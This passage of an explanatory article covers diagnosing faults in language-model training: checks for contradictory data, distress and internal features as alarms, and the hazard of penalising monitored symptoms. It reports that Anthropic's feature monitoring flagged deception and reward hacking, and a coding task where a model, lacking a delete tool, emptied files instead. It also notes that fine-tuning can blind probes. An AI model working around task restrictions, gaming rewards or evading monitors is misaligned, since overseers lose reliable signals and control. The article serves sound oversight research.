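6. Compare the rewards of broken and healthy answers to the same prompt, and compare the training reward with a separate measure of quality.
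7. Search the training data for similar prompts with incompatible targets, then repeat a short run without them. A second run should leave out the same number of randomly chosen examples, because removing any data changes the training.

Contradictory targets come last because confirming them takes a lot of work, but they aren't always the least likely cause. If the symptom first appeared when a new dataset was added, it would make sense to search that dataset right after the first three checks.

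### Distress as an alarm

Apparent negative emotion, like broken text, can be a sign of a bad training task. Anthropic had language models rate the apparent emotion in Mythos Preview's training transcripts and found negative emotion in 3.6% of its environments (training tasks with their tools and scoring). The main causes were repeated failure, sometimes because the environment was broken, and reasoning that went in circles. The company sometimes used these signs to find and fix badly posed tasks. But the signs can mislead, because the model sometimes mirrored a user's sadness in emotional support tasks where nothing was wrong with the training.

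Anthropic also identified features inside the model associated with concepts such as distress, deception and reward hacking, and flagged transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. A filter this broad flags mostly ordinary text. If it flags 1% of transcripts and a fault affects only 0.01%, at most one flagged transcript in 100 can contain the fault. Anthropic therefore had a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into groups, discarded groups with an innocent explanation, such as fiction about the concept, and read the most concerning ones.

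This process uncovered a coding task in which the model was supposed to delete files but, because of a bug, had no tool for doing so. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature associated with guilt and shame became active as the model considered this. This workaround was a valid solution, so neither a loop count nor the reward would have revealed the bug. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such workarounds could teach the model to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

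### Penalising the symptom

Developers who can measure a symptom may want to penalize it in the training reward, which can disable the alarm without fixing the fault. Suppose the penalty cuts the alarm's sensitivity from 60% to 5% and its false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%. Of the 2,000 invented runs, the alarm would now flag 5 faulty ones and 19 healthy ones. It would miss 95 of the 100 faulty runs instead of 40, but a team that only followed up its alarms wouldn't notice, because the predictive value would be 21%, almost the same as before.

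*Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) argues that a model trained with a repetition penalty adapts its internal representations to the penalty without undoing the underlying collapse. Its own method keeps the correction out of the training gradient, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter model it reduced the repetition of word pairs from 0.073 to nearly zero. This result supports the method as a repair, but it is only weak evidence about what penalties do during training.

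A penalty can also replace one symptom with another. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) trained models with a bonus for short correct answers and tried three sizes of length penalty on wrong ones. With all three, the reasoning eventually became very short and accuracy fell. A monitor that counted only cut-offs would probably have shown an improvement. One run without the penalty on wrong answers also collapsed, so removing it wasn't a complete fix.

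Verma recommends a repetition penalty and a stronger KL penalty when a model exploits its reward through repetition. This can be reasonable, because in that case part of the problem is that the reward favors repetition. Training directly against loops also worked for Kutalev and Markoff, who wanted to reduce loops, not diagnose another fault. But if the loops come from mislabelled problems or a broken tool, a penalty may only make the model's failed outputs shorter.

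The same concern applies to distress. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz warns against optimizing for the welfare a model expresses. He argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained to answer them a certain way, though he doesn't know what caused this. If training teaches a model to sound calm, sounding calm no longer shows that its tasks are well posed.

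Training can also make internal signals unreliable. De Negri and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning changed a model's activations enough that a probe could no longer detect a harmful state. Anthropic sometimes fixed the training problems that its feature monitoring revealed, but it never used the features' activity directly as a training signal. Developers can likewise use loop counts to find faulty tasks while keeping the counts out of the reward. If they need a repetition penalty, they should base their alarm on something the penalty doesn't target, such as held-out accuracy.
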